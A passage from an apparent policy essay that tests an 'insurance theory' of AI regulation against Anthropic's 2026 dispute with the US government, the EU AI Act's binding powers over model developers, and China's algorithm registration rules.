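Anthropic is the only frontier developer known to have faced such measures from the executive in 2026. A company in its position should want limits on the government as well as on its rivals. It first turned to existing courts.

After the June directive, Anthropic also asked for new rules. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is fairly close to what the insurance theory predicts, because Anthropic was willing to accept a binding power over its models if the law also restrained the officials who used that power.

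But Anthropic did not ask for a body outside the president's control. A fair statutory process would give the company better grounds to challenge an order in court, but a political appointee could still make the decision. Anthropic had also supported regulation before its disputes with the government, so it is hard to tell how much the disputes changed its position. It later decided to admit METR's evaluators, who might be credible witnesses if officials again said its models were unsafe, although Anthropic has not given that as its reason.

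### The European Union and China

The European Union has gone further than the United States in giving an outside body binding powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine the developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. A new national government cannot dismiss the Commission or repeal the Act alone. For a national leader who expects to lose office, *s* is therefore higher than it would be for a domestic agency.

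Leaders did not necessarily create the EU AI Act as insurance against losing power. Hadfield notes that the original 2021 bill followed familiar methods of product-safety regulation. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it does little to restrain a government where its opponents might fear it most. The European Commission both enforces the law and proposes changes to it. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, which suggests that a check protected from any one government can still weaken when political priorities change.

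China requires companies to register certain algorithms and chatbots with the state. This oversight is binding, because a company that ignores it can lose access to the Chinese market. It is not independent of the Communist Party, which controls the regulators and does not expect to lose office. The insurance theory predicts this combination of strict control over companies and no outside check on the party. But a one-party state would probably regulate AI this way whether or not its leaders had thought about insurance, so China's example adds little evidence for the theory.
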